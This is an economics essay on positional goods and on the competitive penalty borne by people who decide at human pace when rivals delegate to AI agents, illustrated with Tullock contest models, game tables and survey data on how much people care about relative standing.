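# Positional goods, status and the competitive cost of holding back from AI

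## What is a positional good, and what counts as restraint?

A positional good is one whose value or availability to a person depends on how that person stands relative to others. Examples are the top job in a firm and a house on the seafront. A warm room or a cure for an infection is an absolute good, because it benefits a person about as much whatever the neighbours have. Economists and philosophers have used this distinction since the 1970s, mostly in arguments about consumption, taxes and schooling. People can now hand purchases, negotiations and job applications to AI agents, programs that decide and act on their owners' behalf much faster than the owners could. Some people would rather keep deciding for themselves, and how much they lose by doing so probably depends on which kind of good they want.

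Suppose a house by the beach comes up for sale in a small town. Ines has told an AI agent what she wants and what she can pay. The agent reads the survey, compares past sales and makes an offer within the hour. Her neighbour Paul wants the same house and has the same money, but he wants to see it twice, in different weather, and talk it over with his family first. By the weekend the house has gone to Ines. She may have lost something too, since she did not quite choose the house herself, and if the agent misread her wishes she will live with the mistake for years. Paul was no slower than he would have been ten years earlier, when he and Ines would have had an even chance, but his chances fell because Ines used an agent.

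Suppose Ines and Paul are both shopping for a boiler. Ines's agent finds a good one by lunchtime. Paul takes three weeks, puts up with his old boiler in the meantime and perhaps pays a little more. Ines's purchase takes nothing from him, because the factory can make another.

### From relative needs to the positional economy

The idea behind positional goods is older than the term. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of their fellows, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". He expected living standards in the advanced countries to rise between fourfold and eightfold in a century. Barring major wars and a large growth in population, he thought, people might by then have satisfied their absolute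 needs and turned their energies elsewhere. He saw no such prospect for relative needs, because they rise with the general standard of living.

Keynes sorted wants by motive, but motive doesn't always determine whether growth can satisfy a want for everyone. Paul wants the beach house because he likes to swim before breakfast. He would want it even if nobody else in town owned a house, so by Keynes's test his need is absolute. Yet growth cannot provide a beach house for everyone who likes to swim.

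Sir Roy Harrod, another British economist, came closer to this problem in a short 1958 essay on whether growth could ever satisfy people's wants. He called satisfactions that a minority can enjoy but the majority never could "oligarchic wealth", and those that everyone can have "democratic wealth". His examples of oligarchic wealth, as the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal recounts in *What is a positional good?* (2025), included living in the choicest part of New York, owning old masterpieces, and keeping mansions and private parks that need a large staff. Machines can now do some of the staff's work, but they cannot increase the supply of old masterpieces or enlarge the choicest part of New York.

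The term comes from *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) by Fred Hirsch, a financial journalist who became a professor at Warwick. Hirsch split the economy in two. The material economy consists of physical goods, and services that can be mechanised, whose output can keep growing with productivity without making them worse. The positional economy consists of goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or that deteriorate as more people use them. Nature or history limits the supply of landscapes and Old Masters. The limit on a status symbol is social, because it loses its point once most people own one. An "undiscovered" holiday spot differs from a status symbol in that visitors like it for itself, but too many visitors spoil what they came for, even though the place may stay just as beautiful.

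Hirsch wanted to explain why economic growth disappoints people. He argued that once people have enough food, clothing and shelter, they turn to suburban homes, leisure land and superior jobs, which growth cannot supply to everyone. If AI makes material goods even cheaper, his argument implies that positional goods will make up a larger share of what people strive for.

### Crowding, auctions and longer screening

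Hirsch described several ways of settling who gets a positional good when more people want it than can have it.

If nothing restricts access, the good becomes crowded and gets worse. Hirsch's main example is the suburb. A family moves to the edge of the city for quiet and a short walk to open fields. Other families move there for the same reasons, the streets fill, and a newer suburb eventually cuts the older one off from the countryside. Each family made a reasonable choice given what it knew, but they all lost the quiet and the nearby fields they had moved for.

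Where zoning rules and property rights do restrict access, a market allocates the good like an auction with many more bidders than lots. Hirsch's example is land for leisure, such as a plot for a country cottage. The plots go to the people who can pay the most, so a buyer's chances depend on their rank in income and wealth. If everyone's income doubled, much the same families would get the plots, at a higher price.

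Employers use qualifications to sort candidates for leadership jobs. As more people compete for the same few senior posts, employers screen harder and candidates stay longer in education. A post that used to go to someone with modest schooling now goes to someone with much more. Hirsch compared the process to an obstacle course that keeps getting longer.

Ines and Paul competed in an auction, but an agent could play the same part in a screening process by drafting applications or rehearsing interviews. It can do less about crowding. It might get its owner to the quiet beach before the others, but it cannot stop the beach from getting crowded.

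Hirsch's description of this kind of competition as a zero-sum game, in which the winners gain exactly what the losers lose, is a little too simple. Tyssedal notes that a town can often fit a few more houses, so one family's gain need not be another's loss, and that the process as a whole tends to be worse than zero-sum, because the rivals spend time and money to end up in roughly the same order. Yvette Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, finds the label wrong for most of what philosophers now call positional competition and proposes "win-lose" instead, meaning that one party can gain only by making another worse off, but the amounts need not match. "Win-lose" is the more useful description of the disadvantage of deciding slowly, because Paul's loss may well be larger or smaller than Ines's gain.

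### Three definitions under one name

Hirsch never defined positional goods precisely, and later writers have used the term in different ways. Tyssedal reconstructs a definition from Hirsch's book. Positional goods are scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and at least if their quality is not to suffer. Scarcity is part of the definition because the supply of seawater is also fixed, yet nobody competes for it. The goods must also lack a good substitute. Tyssedal suggests calling them fixed-supply goods. They are positional because access to them depends on a person's position in the distribution of something else, usually money.

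Schneider (2007), in *The Nature, History and Significance of the Concept of Positional Goods*, instead took Hirsch's positional goods to be those that satisfy at least some owners by raising their social status, a satisfaction only a minority can have. Hirsch's own examples count against this reading. One is the foreshore that gives access to the sea, and a person can enjoy a beach without feeling superior to anybody.

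Most economists follow Robert Frank of Cornell University in defining a positional good as one whose value depends heavily on how it compares with others in its category. "Comparative good" is the clearer name. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004), Frank explained that whether a suit is nice depends on what the people around the wearer have on. The comparison often involves status, but it need not. Tyssedal gives the example of a pair of headphones that sounds worse to its owner after an afternoon with a better pair, even if no one else knows about it.

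Philosophers mostly use a definition from Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's 2006 paper on equality. Brighouse had already set out its core in a 2004 blog post, *More on Positional Goods*, where he wrote that a good is positional if its absolute value to the people who have it depends on their place in the distribution of that good. Brighouse and Swift's main examples are education, legal representation and political influence. People want these largely to win something else, such as a job, a lawsuit or an election, so Tyssedal calls the most important goods of this kind "competitive means". Brighouse and Swift also count health as a "latent" positional good, because healthy people do better in the competition for jobs, even though most people want health for its own sake.

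These definitions cover different goods. Seafront land is a fixed-supply good for every owner, because nobody can make more coast. It is a comparative good only for an owner who cares how the plot compares with others. On Brighouse and Swift's definition, as Drissen explains, it is positional only to the extent that its value to the owner depends on how many other people have such a plot.

Tailors, by contrast, can sew as many suits as people order, but a suit that looked smart last year looks shabby once everyone else in the room wears a better one. A suit worn to a job interview, unlike one worn to a wedding, is also a means of competing for the job.

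A degree has both positional and non-positional value. Graduates can use what they learned regardless of how much anyone else learned, but a degree becomes less useful for getting a particular job as more of the other applicants have one. Universities can expand, so ordinary degrees are not in fixed supply, although places at elite universities are. Christopher Freiman points out in *Priority and Position* that, under Brighouse and Swift's definition, increasing the total supply of a positional good does nothing for people with less of it unless it changes their rank.

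Writers regularly conflate these senses. Xiao (2024), for instance, defines positional goods by the consumer's relative position in consumption, but credits the idea to Hirsch and quotes a phrase of his about scarcity and crowding. The distinction matters for interpreting evidence, because a finding about comparative goods may not apply to competitive means. Tyssedal points out that spending on health follows the pattern of goods that people do *not* value by comparison, although health can be a competitive means.

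### Rivalry without vanity

Tyssedal's most important point for anyone worried about the disadvantages of deciding slowly is that fixed supply is enough to cause wasteful rivalry, even if nobody cares about status. For example, ten families in a town might all want one of the only two plots by the water because they like to swim, and not care what the others think of them. Each family can improve its chances by working longer hours and bidding more. If they all do, the price goes up, everyone has less free time, and still only two families get the plots. Telling the families to stop envying one another would be useless, because they are competing for a place to swim.

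Frank, who defines positional goods by comparison, gives the example of housing and schools. In the United States, better schools tend to be in areas with more expensive houses, partly because property taxes help pay for schools. The median new house grew from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to over 2,300 in 2000, while the median family's real income hardly moved. Frank argued that even parents who did not care about the size of their house had to buy a bigger one than they could comfortably afford or send their children to a below-average school. In a later article, *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) attributed such arms races less to envy than to the fact that many important rewards depend on relative consumption.

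Fixed supply and comparison could easily both drive rivalry for houses on the same street, and how much each contributes in real housing markets is a separate question. Frank attributes the growth in house size to comparison, arguing that when the rich build bigger, they change what the people just below them consider an acceptable house, and so on down the income scale. Tyssedal offers fixed supply as a source of hypotheses that economists have yet to test, and gives no estimate.

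Tyssedal also argues that fixed supply is the more basic idea, and uses it to challenge a well-known claim by Brighouse and Swift. They held that when those with the most of a positional good lose some of it, those with the least benefit in at least one respect. In Tyssedal's example, ten candidates compete for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the gaps in education shrink but everyone keeps the same rank, the same three people get the jobs. If the gaps disappear, there are still only three jobs, and employers must find some other way to choose. The harm comes from the scarcity of the jobs, which also causes the competition for education.

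The example works because even the slightest lead decides who is hired. Real employers are less exact, and if luck plays some part in hiring, a smaller gap improves the fourth candidate's chances. Brighouse and Swift are right about that candidate at least. How strongly a lead affects who wins also determines how much someone loses by falling behind, and economists have built models of contests to calculate that loss.

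### Restraint, forgone gains and penalties

In economics, a *principal* is the person or group on whose behalf an agent acts. Paul and Ines are principals, as are families, firms and town councils. *Delegation* means letting an AI decide and act without waiting for the principal's judgment. *Restraint* means keeping decisions at human pace, or refusing to delegate some of them. A principal can exercise restraint and still use a good deal of technology. Paul does so if he asks an AI system what the beach house is worth and then thinks about the answer for three days. Restraint can also be partial, as when a principal lets an AI control the boiler but not make decisions about the house. It matters particularly to groups, because a council that debates and votes is slower than almost any single person.

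Restraint can disadvantage a principal in two ways. A *forgone gain* is what the principal would have gained by delegating, when it keeps everything it already has. A *penalty for restraint* is a loss the principal suffers because its rivals delegate, measured against its position before they did.

Suppose Ines's agent saves her €300 on the boiler. Paul could have saved the same with an agent but didn't use one, so his forgone gain is €300. His penalty is zero, because he pays what he would have paid if Ines had not used an agent either. Now suppose the beach house is worth €100,000 more to each of them than the next best house in town. If both decide at human pace, each has an even chance of getting it, and Paul's chance is worth €50,000. If Ines's agent raises her chance to four in five, his falls to one in five and is worth €20,000. He is €30,000 worse off, though he has changed nothing.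 If he hires an agent too, the chances are even again, but both of them have paid for an agent.

Paul lost something real, a chance at the house, even though he never owned it. Frank's job interview example has the same structure. When some candidates wear expensive tailored suits, Frank observed, the others become less likely to impress the interviewer, even if they dress as they would have before.

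Penalties like this are much older than AI. Donald Hirsch, Fred's son, described one in an essay looking back on the book after 25 years, published with the *Note Biografiche* on his father. Once most women in Britain went out to work, households with two earners bid against one another for well-placed houses, and a woman who might have preferred to stay at home had to work just to meet basic material aspirations. In *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, Ed Hopkins and Tatiana Kornienko derived a similar penalty from a mathematical model that assumes people care about their rank in the consumption of one positional good. The model implies that almost everyone in a richer society spends more on showing off, and that a person with any given income is worse off there than someone with the same income in a poorer society. This result concerns people who care about status, whereas the women Donald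 Hirsch described need not have cared about it to feel pressure to work.

Few things are purely positional or purely absolute. The beach house's roof keeps the rain off no matter who else has a roof. Education can move one applicant ahead of another, but, as Donald Hirsch pointed out, it can also make a whole economy more productive. A penalty affects only the positional part of a good's value.

A forgone gain can also turn into a penalty later, because access to a fixed-supply good depends on relative means. If Ines's agent saves her money on boilers, insurance and electricity year after year, she will come to the next auction of a house by the beach with more to spend than Paul, who passed up those savings. Passing them up did not make him poorer, but he loses the house because Ines can now outbid him. The gains he forgoes harm him only if someone uses the equivalent sum to outbid him for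 something he wants.

The thesis to test is that restraint is penalised mainly where ends are positional, and that where ends are absolute, a restrained principal mostly just forgoes a gain. It would count against the thesis if people who decide slowly lost health or comfort they already had as others sped up, or if they competed successfully in auctions and job markets full of AI agents. Even if the thesis is true, its practical importance depends on which human ends are positional, and on how many of them people could give up without much regret.

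## Why does a contest for position penalise holding back?

When Ines's agent raised her chance at the beach house to four in five, Paul's fell to one in five. That example took the odds as given and ignored what each spent trying to win. Someone who faces a stronger rival may try harder or decide it's no longer worth trying, and the rival will plan for that. Economists often analyse such problems with a model that goes back to Gordon Tullock's 1980 essay *Efficient Rent Seeking*. Rent seeking means spending resources to capture something that already exists, such as a government licence, without producing more of it.

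### Two rivals and one prize

Suppose, as before, that the beach house is worth V more to Ines and to Paul than the next best house in town. Each can put effort into getting it, such as hours of searching, surveys and calls to the seller. Ines puts in x units of effort at a cost of c per unit, and Paul puts in y units at a cost of d per unit. Both bear these costs whether they win or lose. In a Tullock contest Ines wins with probability

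xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

and Paul wins otherwise. The exponent r is the *decisiveness* of the contest, meaning how strongly a lead in effort determines who wins. If r is 0, effort makes no difference and each has an even chance. If r is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which every unit of effort is a ticket. As r grows, even a small lead comes close to settling the matter.

Take r = 1. Ines's expected payoff is the prize times her chance of winning it, minus what she spends:

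V · x / (x + y) − c · x

Extra effort raises her chance at a rate of y / (x + y)² per unit, so she adds effort until V · y / (x + y)² equals c. Paul adds effort until V · x / (x + y)² equals d. At that point neither can gain by changing only their own effort, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Dividing the first condition by the second gives y / x = c / d, or c · x = d · y. The two rivals therefore spend the same amount, however different their costs, and the one with cheaper effort gets more of it for the money. Ines's chance of winning is

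p = d / (c + d)

Each of them spends V · p · (1 − p). Subtracting that from V · p leaves Ines with V · p², the prize times her chance squared. Paul's payoff is also V times the square of his chance. In *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026) derive the equilibrium efforts for any number of players. With two players, their result gives the same odds.

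### One delegates, then both

Suppose the house is worth V = 100, in thousands of euros, and a unit of effort costs 1 at human pace. With equal costs, Ines and Paul each put in 25 units, win half the time and net 25 on average. Together they spend half the value of the house competing for it.

Now suppose an AI agent cuts the cost of effort to a tenth. That figure is only illustrative, and experiments would have to measure how much real agents gain for their owners. If both people delegate, each puts in 250 units at 0.1 apiece, ten times as much effort as before. Each still spends 25, wins half the time and nets 25, so neither is better off.

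If only Ines delegates, her chance rises to 1 / 1.1, or 91 per cent, and she nets 82.6. Paul's chance falls to 9 per cent and he nets 0.83. His penalty for holding back is 25 minus 0.83, or about 24.2.

Paul does not fight back in this equilibrium. He cuts his effort from 25 units to about 8. Had he kept it at 25 while Ines put in her 83, he would have won 23 per cent of the time and lost 1.8 on average. A smaller advantage for Ines also does a good deal of damage:

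| Ines's cost advantage | Paul's chance | Paul nets | Ines nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Twofold | 33% | 11.1 | 44.4 |
| Fourfold | 20% | 4.0 | 64.0 |
| Tenfold | 9% | 0.83 | 82.6 |

The fourfold row matches the odds in the original example, where Paul lost €30,000. Here he loses €21,000, because he spends €9,000 less on a fight he now expects to lose.

The contest is least wasteful when only Ines delegates. She and Paul then net 83.5 together, compared with 50 when both delegate or neither does, because neither fights hard when the result is nearly settled. Paul's penalty is therefore a poor measure of what society loses, since most of it is a transfer to Ines. Anyone who objects to the penalty needs a reason to care about Paul's share or his freedom to decide slowly.

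Holding back carries no penalty when the good is absolute. Suppose that Ines and Paul each have damp in a house they already own. Curing it is worth 100 to each of them, and the chance of a cure is x / (x + 25), where x is the owner's own effort and 25 represents how hard the damp is to cure. At human pace the best choice is 25 units of effort, which gives an even chance and a net gain of 25, as in the contest. If Ines's agent cuts the burden of each unit of effort to a tenth, she puts in 133 units, cures the damp 84 per cent of the time and nets 70.9. Paul still nets 25, so his forgone gain is 45.9 but his penalty is zero. If he delegates too, they both net 70.9, whereas in the contest for the beach house they would both be back at 25.

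The two problems have the same formula and starting point. The only difference is that the damp problem has a fixed number, 25, where the contest has a rival's effort, because damp does not get worse when a neighbour gets better at curing it.

Contestants can also end up worse off when they all speed up. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) presents a theoretical model of research assistants competing for PhD places. Generative AI makes them all more productive, but the number of places stays the same. More of them then produce strong applications, so a strong application gives a smaller chance of admission, and the assistants may end up worse off than before. It also becomes harder to judge them by their polished routine work. Academic economics went through something similar before generative AI existed. Wang cites figures showing that submissions to the five leading economics journals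 nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while the number of published articles fell. The acceptance rate dropped from about 15 per cent to 6 per cent, and the average paper nearly tripled in length.

### The dilemma of delegating

So far, the only cost of delegating has been money. Many people would also lose something they care about, such as a say over where they live or the habit of deciding things together as a family. Let K be the value that the person who delegates places on what they lose. The table gives Ines's payoff first and Paul's second.

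| | Paul holds back | Paul delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines holds back** | 25, 25 | 0.83, 82.6 − K |
| **Ines delegates** | 82.6 − K, 0.83 | 25 − K, 25 − K |

If Paul holds back, Ines gains by delegating as long as K is less than 82.6 − 25, or about 57.6. If Paul delegates, she gains by delegating too as long as K is less than 25 − 0.83, or about 24.2. So when K is between zero and about 24.2, each does better to delegate whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. If K is 10, both delegate and each nets 15, but each would have had 25 if both had held back.

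Rivals who meet repeatedly can both hold back, because each can threaten to delegate in every later round if the other ever does. With K = 10, the threat works if each values the next round at least 83 per cent as much as the present one. It might work between two firms that bid for the same contracts every month, but it cannot work for a family that buys a house once or twice in a lifetime.

When K is between about 24.2 and 57.6, each player prefers to do the opposite of the other. With K = 40, a lone delegator gets 42.6. The other player then does best to hold back and get 0.83, since delegating as well would leave both at −15. Whoever commits to delegating first therefore gets the better place. This may describe some contests in which people on both sides dislike handing over control. When K is above 57.6, neither player delegates.

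People also differ in how much they mind delegating. Suppose the loss from giving up the decision is 5 for Ines and 40 for Paul. Ines delegates whether or not Paul does, and Paul, knowing that, still holds back. He isn't caught in a prisoner's dilemma, because he would rather lose the house than give up the decision. But he bears the full penalty of 24.2 because he values his own judgment more than Ines values hers. If the same thing happened in contest after contest, the people who cared most about deciding for themselves would end up with few of the positional goods.

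K can also come from the agent's mistakes. Suppose Ines's agent misreads her wishes so often that a house it wins is worth only 50 to her on average. Díaz-García and colleagues' equations imply that the odds depend on each player's cost divided by the value of the prize to that player, so her tenfold advantage shrinks to fivefold. She now nets 34.7, up from 25 without an agent, and Paul nets 2.8. A mediocre agent helps its owner only a little but harms her rival almost as much as an excellent one would. If both use such agents, each nets 12.5, half of what they had at human pace, but whoever stopped first would net only 2.8.

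### How luck protects the slow

These losses depend heavily on decisiveness. For other values of r, the same reasoning as before gives odds of (d / c)ʳ to 1 in Ines's favour. Each rival spends r · V · p · (1 − p), and Ines nets V · p · (1 − r · (1 − p)). With Ines's costs cut tenfold, Paul fares as follows:

| Decisiveness r | Paul nets before | Paul's chance after | Paul nets after | Share lost |
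|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45 | 39% | 34 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 24% | 14.9 | 60% |
| 1 | 25 | 9% | 0.83 | 97% |

At r = 0.2, a tenfold cost advantage gives odds of only about 1.6 to 1. Luck mostly decides the outcome, and because effort achieves little, neither side puts in much. The pressure to delegate also weakens. The prisoner's dilemma now arises only when K is below about 11, so someone who would lose 15 by delegating would refuse, though the same person would delegate at r = 1.

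If a seller accepts the first reasonable offer, speed largely decides who gets the house. If the seller instead collects offers until Friday and then chooses, Paul has time to see the house twice, and a rival buyer whose AI agent answered within the hour gains nothing from its speed, though the agent may still write a better offer.

The formulas can fail when decisiveness, r, is above 1. According to Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), who call r "discriminatory power" in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, r ≤ 1 guarantees a single contest a unique equilibrium without randomised choices, however unequal the rivals' costs. The extreme case above 1 is the all-pay auction, in which the highest effort wins for certain and everybody bears the cost of their own effort. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) contrasts it with Tullock's lottery.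 In an all-pay auction, two equally matched rivals who know each other's costs spend the entire prize between them on average, so neither gains anything overall. If Ines's cost of effort then falls to a tenth of Paul's, his chance of winning drops to one in twenty, but his average net gain is still zero, so by this measure he suffers no penalty.

The penalty in money therefore doesn't keep growing with decisiveness. With a tenfold advantage, it peaks at just under 26 when r is about 0.8, then falls because competitors in more decisive contests were already spending most of what the prize was worth. Someone who holds back loses most in contests that used to leave competitors with a worthwhile gain. Paul might see it differently if he mostly wants the house and doesn't much mind what he spends, because his chance of getting it keeps falling as decisiveness rises.

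The model so far assumes that the hundredth hour of effort costs the same as the first. In *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025), whose model includes a term for swimmers who draft behind one another, each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The odds then equal the square root of the cost ratio, so a tenfold advantage gives odds of 3.2 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, and Paul does as well as in the middle row of the table. Rising costs are realistic for people, who get tired, but may not be for software, since a second copy of an agent costs about as much to run as the first. If only Paul's costs rise in this way, Ines's lead grows with the size of the prize.

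### More rivals, and the option of leaving

Paul always finds at least a little effort worthwhile when there are two players, but he may not when there are three or more. In Díaz-García and colleagues' equilibrium for three players who value the prize equally, the player with the highest cost drops out if that cost is at least the sum of the other two players' costs.

Suppose that Ines has a sister who also wants the beach house, and that agents only halve the cost of effort for each of them. Their costs of 0.5 add up to 1, which is Paul's cost, so he puts in nothing and has no chance of winning. Against Ines alone, with the same advantage, he would have won a third of the time. As the number of rivals grows, a smaller gap in costs is enough to shut him out. Ten equal rivals shut him out if each has cut costs by a tenth.

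One owner can also act as several rivals. Díaz-García and colleagues study a coordinator who fields two subordinates and rewards each in proportion to its share of their joint effort. If the coordinator and an outsider value the prize equally, the coordinator can set rewards that drive the outsider out of the contest when the geometric mean of the subordinates' costs is at most half the outsider's cost. A company could presumably use AI agents as the subordinates.

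A player shut out of a crowded contest loses little, though, because each player stood to gain little. Equally matched players each net V divided by the square of the number of players. If V is 100, each nets 25 with two players, 11.1 with three and only 0.83 with eleven. So when ten of eleven rivals speed up, the eleventh loses any chance of winning but is only 0.83 worse off.

Paul can walk away from the contest. V is the extra value of the beach house over the next best one, so if he leaves he still has a good house further inland, and his penalty can never exceed the 25 he expected from the contest. If he could spend his time on something else worth 10 to him, he would lose at most 15. This limit depends on what he would have after leaving. A defendant in a lawsuit cannot leave without losing the case, and Frank's example of an arms race is similar, since a country that falls too far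 behind its rival may lose its independence.

The model also assumes that contestants can't recover their effort, whether they win or lose. That is true of surveys, hours of preparation and agents' fees, but not of the bid itself, which only the buyer pays and the seller receives. Part of the apparent waste in a housing market is therefore a transfer to people who already own houses by the beach.

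### Overspending on what others see

Most rivalry for position involves whole populations and no single prize. Frank's *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods* (1985) applied the idea to household spending. People know what cars their acquaintances drive, but not what insurance they hold. If comparison matters more for cars than for insurance, households will spend too much on cars and too little on insurance, even though each spends sensibly given what the others do.

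A small example, simpler than Frank's own model, shows how. Every household on a street has 100 to divide between its car and its insurance. Its satisfaction is

log(car) + log(insurance) + log(car ÷ average car)

where each word in brackets stands for the amount spent. The first two terms on their own would make an even split best. The third rewards having a better car than the neighbours. Each household takes the neighbours' cars as given and spends two thirds of its money on its own. But since they all do so, everyone's car is average, the third term is zero, and they have given up insurance for nothing. The loss is as bad as if all their incomes had fallen by about 6 per cent and they had divided the money evenly.

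A household that keeps dividing its money evenly when nobody else does is worse off by the equivalent of about 13 per cent of income, even though it is better insured than its neighbours. Holding back alone is worse than joining in, as it was for Paul when K was small.

Frank compares this waste to an arms race, in which countries overspend on weapons because relative position matters more in weapons than in domestic consumption. If it mattered equally in both, the disadvantage of having less to consume would offset the advantage of having more arms than a rival, and there would be no race. Similarly, if the street example included a fourth term, log(insurance ÷ average insurance), every household would go back to an even split.

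Likewise, Frank's argument implies a distortion in the time and attention people give to AI agents only if some ends are more positional than others. If everyone used agents equally for positional and absolute ends, and compared themselves with others equally in both, the argument would give no reason to expect too much of either use.

### Rank in a society that grows richer

In Hopkins and Kornienko's *Running to Keep in the Same Place* (2004), each person divides their income between a visible positional good and everything else. The model uses methods from auction theory. Buying rank is much like bidding, since a higher bid improves the chance of winning but leaves the winner with less. In equilibrium, people with higher incomes spend more on the visible good, so everyone has the same rank in spending as in income, but they all spend more on it than they would if rank did not matter to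 them.

A simpler version makes the effect of growth easier to follow. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between €20,000 and €40,000, the visible good only confers rank, and a person's satisfaction is the money they have left multiplied by the share of people they outspend. In equilibrium, each person spends on the good an amount equal to the average income of everyone poorer than they are. Someone on €30,000 spends €25,000, keeps €5,000 and outspends half the population. Someone on €40,000 spends €30,000, keeps €10,000 and outspends everybody.

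If every income rises by €10,000, the person who had €30,000 now has €40,000. This person spends €35,000, keeps €5,000 as before and still outspends half the population, so the whole rise is spent on keeping the same rank. Somebody on €40,000 in the poorer society spends €5,000 less on rank, keeps twice as much and outspends twice as many people. Hopkins and Kornienko's result about richer societies compares people on the *same income*, so it doesn't show that growth makes each person worse off than before.

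Following the same person through a period of growth means comparing people at the same rank, as Hopkins and Kornienko later did in *Status, affluence, and inequality* (2009). They found that raising the incomes of the poorest helps the poorest but sharpens the competition, because a little extra spending overtakes more people when incomes are closer together. This can leave people in the middle worse off even if their own incomes have risen. In the simplified model, suppose growth lifts the bottom of the range from €20,000 to €30,000 and leaves the top at €40,000. The person in the middle now earns €35,000 instead of €30,000, but spends €32,500 on rank and keeps €2,500, half as much as before.

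Paul's position in such a society depends on whether his income grows with everyone else's. If AI agents add €10,000 to everyone's income but his, and he stays on €30,000, he falls from the middle to the bottom. Because he cares about his rank, forgoing the gain leaves him worse off than before, even if he isn't bidding against the others for a scarce house.

In *Cardinal Sins?* (2021), Hopkins, one of the inventors of models of this kind, points out a weakness in both Frank's 1985 model and the 2004 game. Because only rank counts, economists construct the equilibrium from the poorest person upward, so what people spend depends only on those below them. In the example above, raising the top incomes from €40,000 to €400,000 without changing anyone's rank would not change what the person on €30,000 spends. Hopkins cites studies of household spending which found that consumption by the rich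 does affect consumption by people who are not rich. Frank's 1985 model also cannot by itself explain his account of houses growing from the top of the income scale downward.

Hopkins's alternative assumption is that the distance between people matters. Someone in the middle may then spend more and feel worse off when the rich pull further ahead, even if the middle income hasn't changed. Under this assumption, the penalty for holding back grows for as long as others keep gaining, whereas if only rank counts, a person who holds back loses something when overtaken but nothing more afterwards, however far ahead the others get. Hopkins notes that the only direct test of the two assumptions he knew of favoured a mixture, so both rank and distance probably matter.

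Distance also affects who would welcome an agreement to compete less. In Hopkins's model, if people mind being behind and enjoy being ahead, cutting visible spending to the best level for society makes everybody better off. If they mind both, the rich are worse off. Hopkins compares the rich to a factory that pollutes a river but isn't harmed itself, because all the harm is downstream. The people with the fastest agents might be in the same position. If so, they would not support a proposal that everyone slow down.

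Haagsma and van Mouche, in *Equilibrium Social Hierarchies*, find that status seeking need not be inefficient, even when status depends only on rank. In their game, each player's payoff depends on the player's action and on how that action ranks among everyone's. If status matters enough compared with the players' other concerns, they all choose the same action. The overspending that Frank described therefore depends on more than a wish for rank.

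### Prizes that grow

The contests above all have a fixed prize, but in practice the prize often isn't fixed. When the price of a positional good rises, somebody may find a way to supply more of it. For example, a town further along the coast can build a road to its own beach. If Ines and Paul each find a house there that they like just as much, their contest is over. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) introduces a model of this supply response and a typology meant to explain why some positional contests are worse than others.

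Effort can also be useful in itself. Two students who compete for a prize in medicine may both become better doctors, which benefits their patients whoever wins. The essay *some status games are worth playing* attributes to a writer named Congleton the more general argument that some status games are wasteful while others benefit people who are not playing.

The contest model can include such benefits. When both rivals delegated, their total effort rose from 50 units to 500 and neither was better off. But if each unit of effort is worth 0.1 to bystanders, their benefit rises from 5 to 50. Bystanders may benefit in this way when two laboratories race to find a cure, but probably not when two applicants polish their cover letters for the same job. The public would therefore lose little from a tax on the applicants' effort.

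When the prize grows, the person who holds back gains less than his rival. Suppose Ines's use of an agent makes the prize more valuable for both her and Paul. With a tenfold disadvantage, Paul nets less than one hundredth of the prize's value, so the prize would have to grow about thirtyfold to return him to the 25 he started with. A benefit that reaches everyone, winner or loser, would help him far more. If he catches the disease that the two laboratories were racing to cure, the medicine will work for him even though he had no part in the race.

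## Which human ends depend on relative standing?

Ines's gain hurt Paul because they both wanted the same beach house. A neighbour's gain can also hurt people who aren't competing for anything, if they judge what they have by what others have. Hirsch argued mostly from examples, but since the late 1990s researchers have tried to measure how much people care about their relative standing, and for which ends.

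### Choosing between two worlds

In the best-known survey, from 1998, the American economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at a school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the other, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) reports that 48 per cent chose the first world, giving up half their income to be ahead. Respondents cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about their relative position in vacation time.

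A single question like this shows only whether a person's concern for position is above or below a certain level. Alpizar and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2005, put a series of such questions to 325 students in Costa Rica. In one of their two formulas, the value of an income x in a society where the average income is m is

x¹⁻ᵍ · (x / m)ᵍ

The *degree of positionality*, g, is the share of the benefit from a little extra income that comes from improved standing. It ranges from 0, where only the absolute amount of income matters, to 1, where only income relative to others matters.

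Each student imagined a grandchild and chose the society in which that grandchild would be most content. In society A, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month and the average income was 360,000. In society B, the average was 240,000, and the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 to 200,000 over the series of questions. A student who likes A and B equally when the grandchild earns 245,000 in B has a g of 0.5. Similar questions covered cars, housing, insurance and vacation days, the number of which was fixed by the grandchild's employer.

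| | Average g | Students with g below 0.25 | Students with g above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.56 | 33% | 47% |
| Cars | 0.55 | 32% | 43% |
| Income | 0.45 | 48% | 34% |
| Insurance | 0.41 | 51% | 30% |
| Vacation | 0.41 | 51% | 31% |

The goods rank in the order Frank's theory predicts, but the gaps are small. By this measure, having more or better than other people accounts for more than two fifths of the value of extra insurance or vacation, and less than three fifths of the value of a better car or house.

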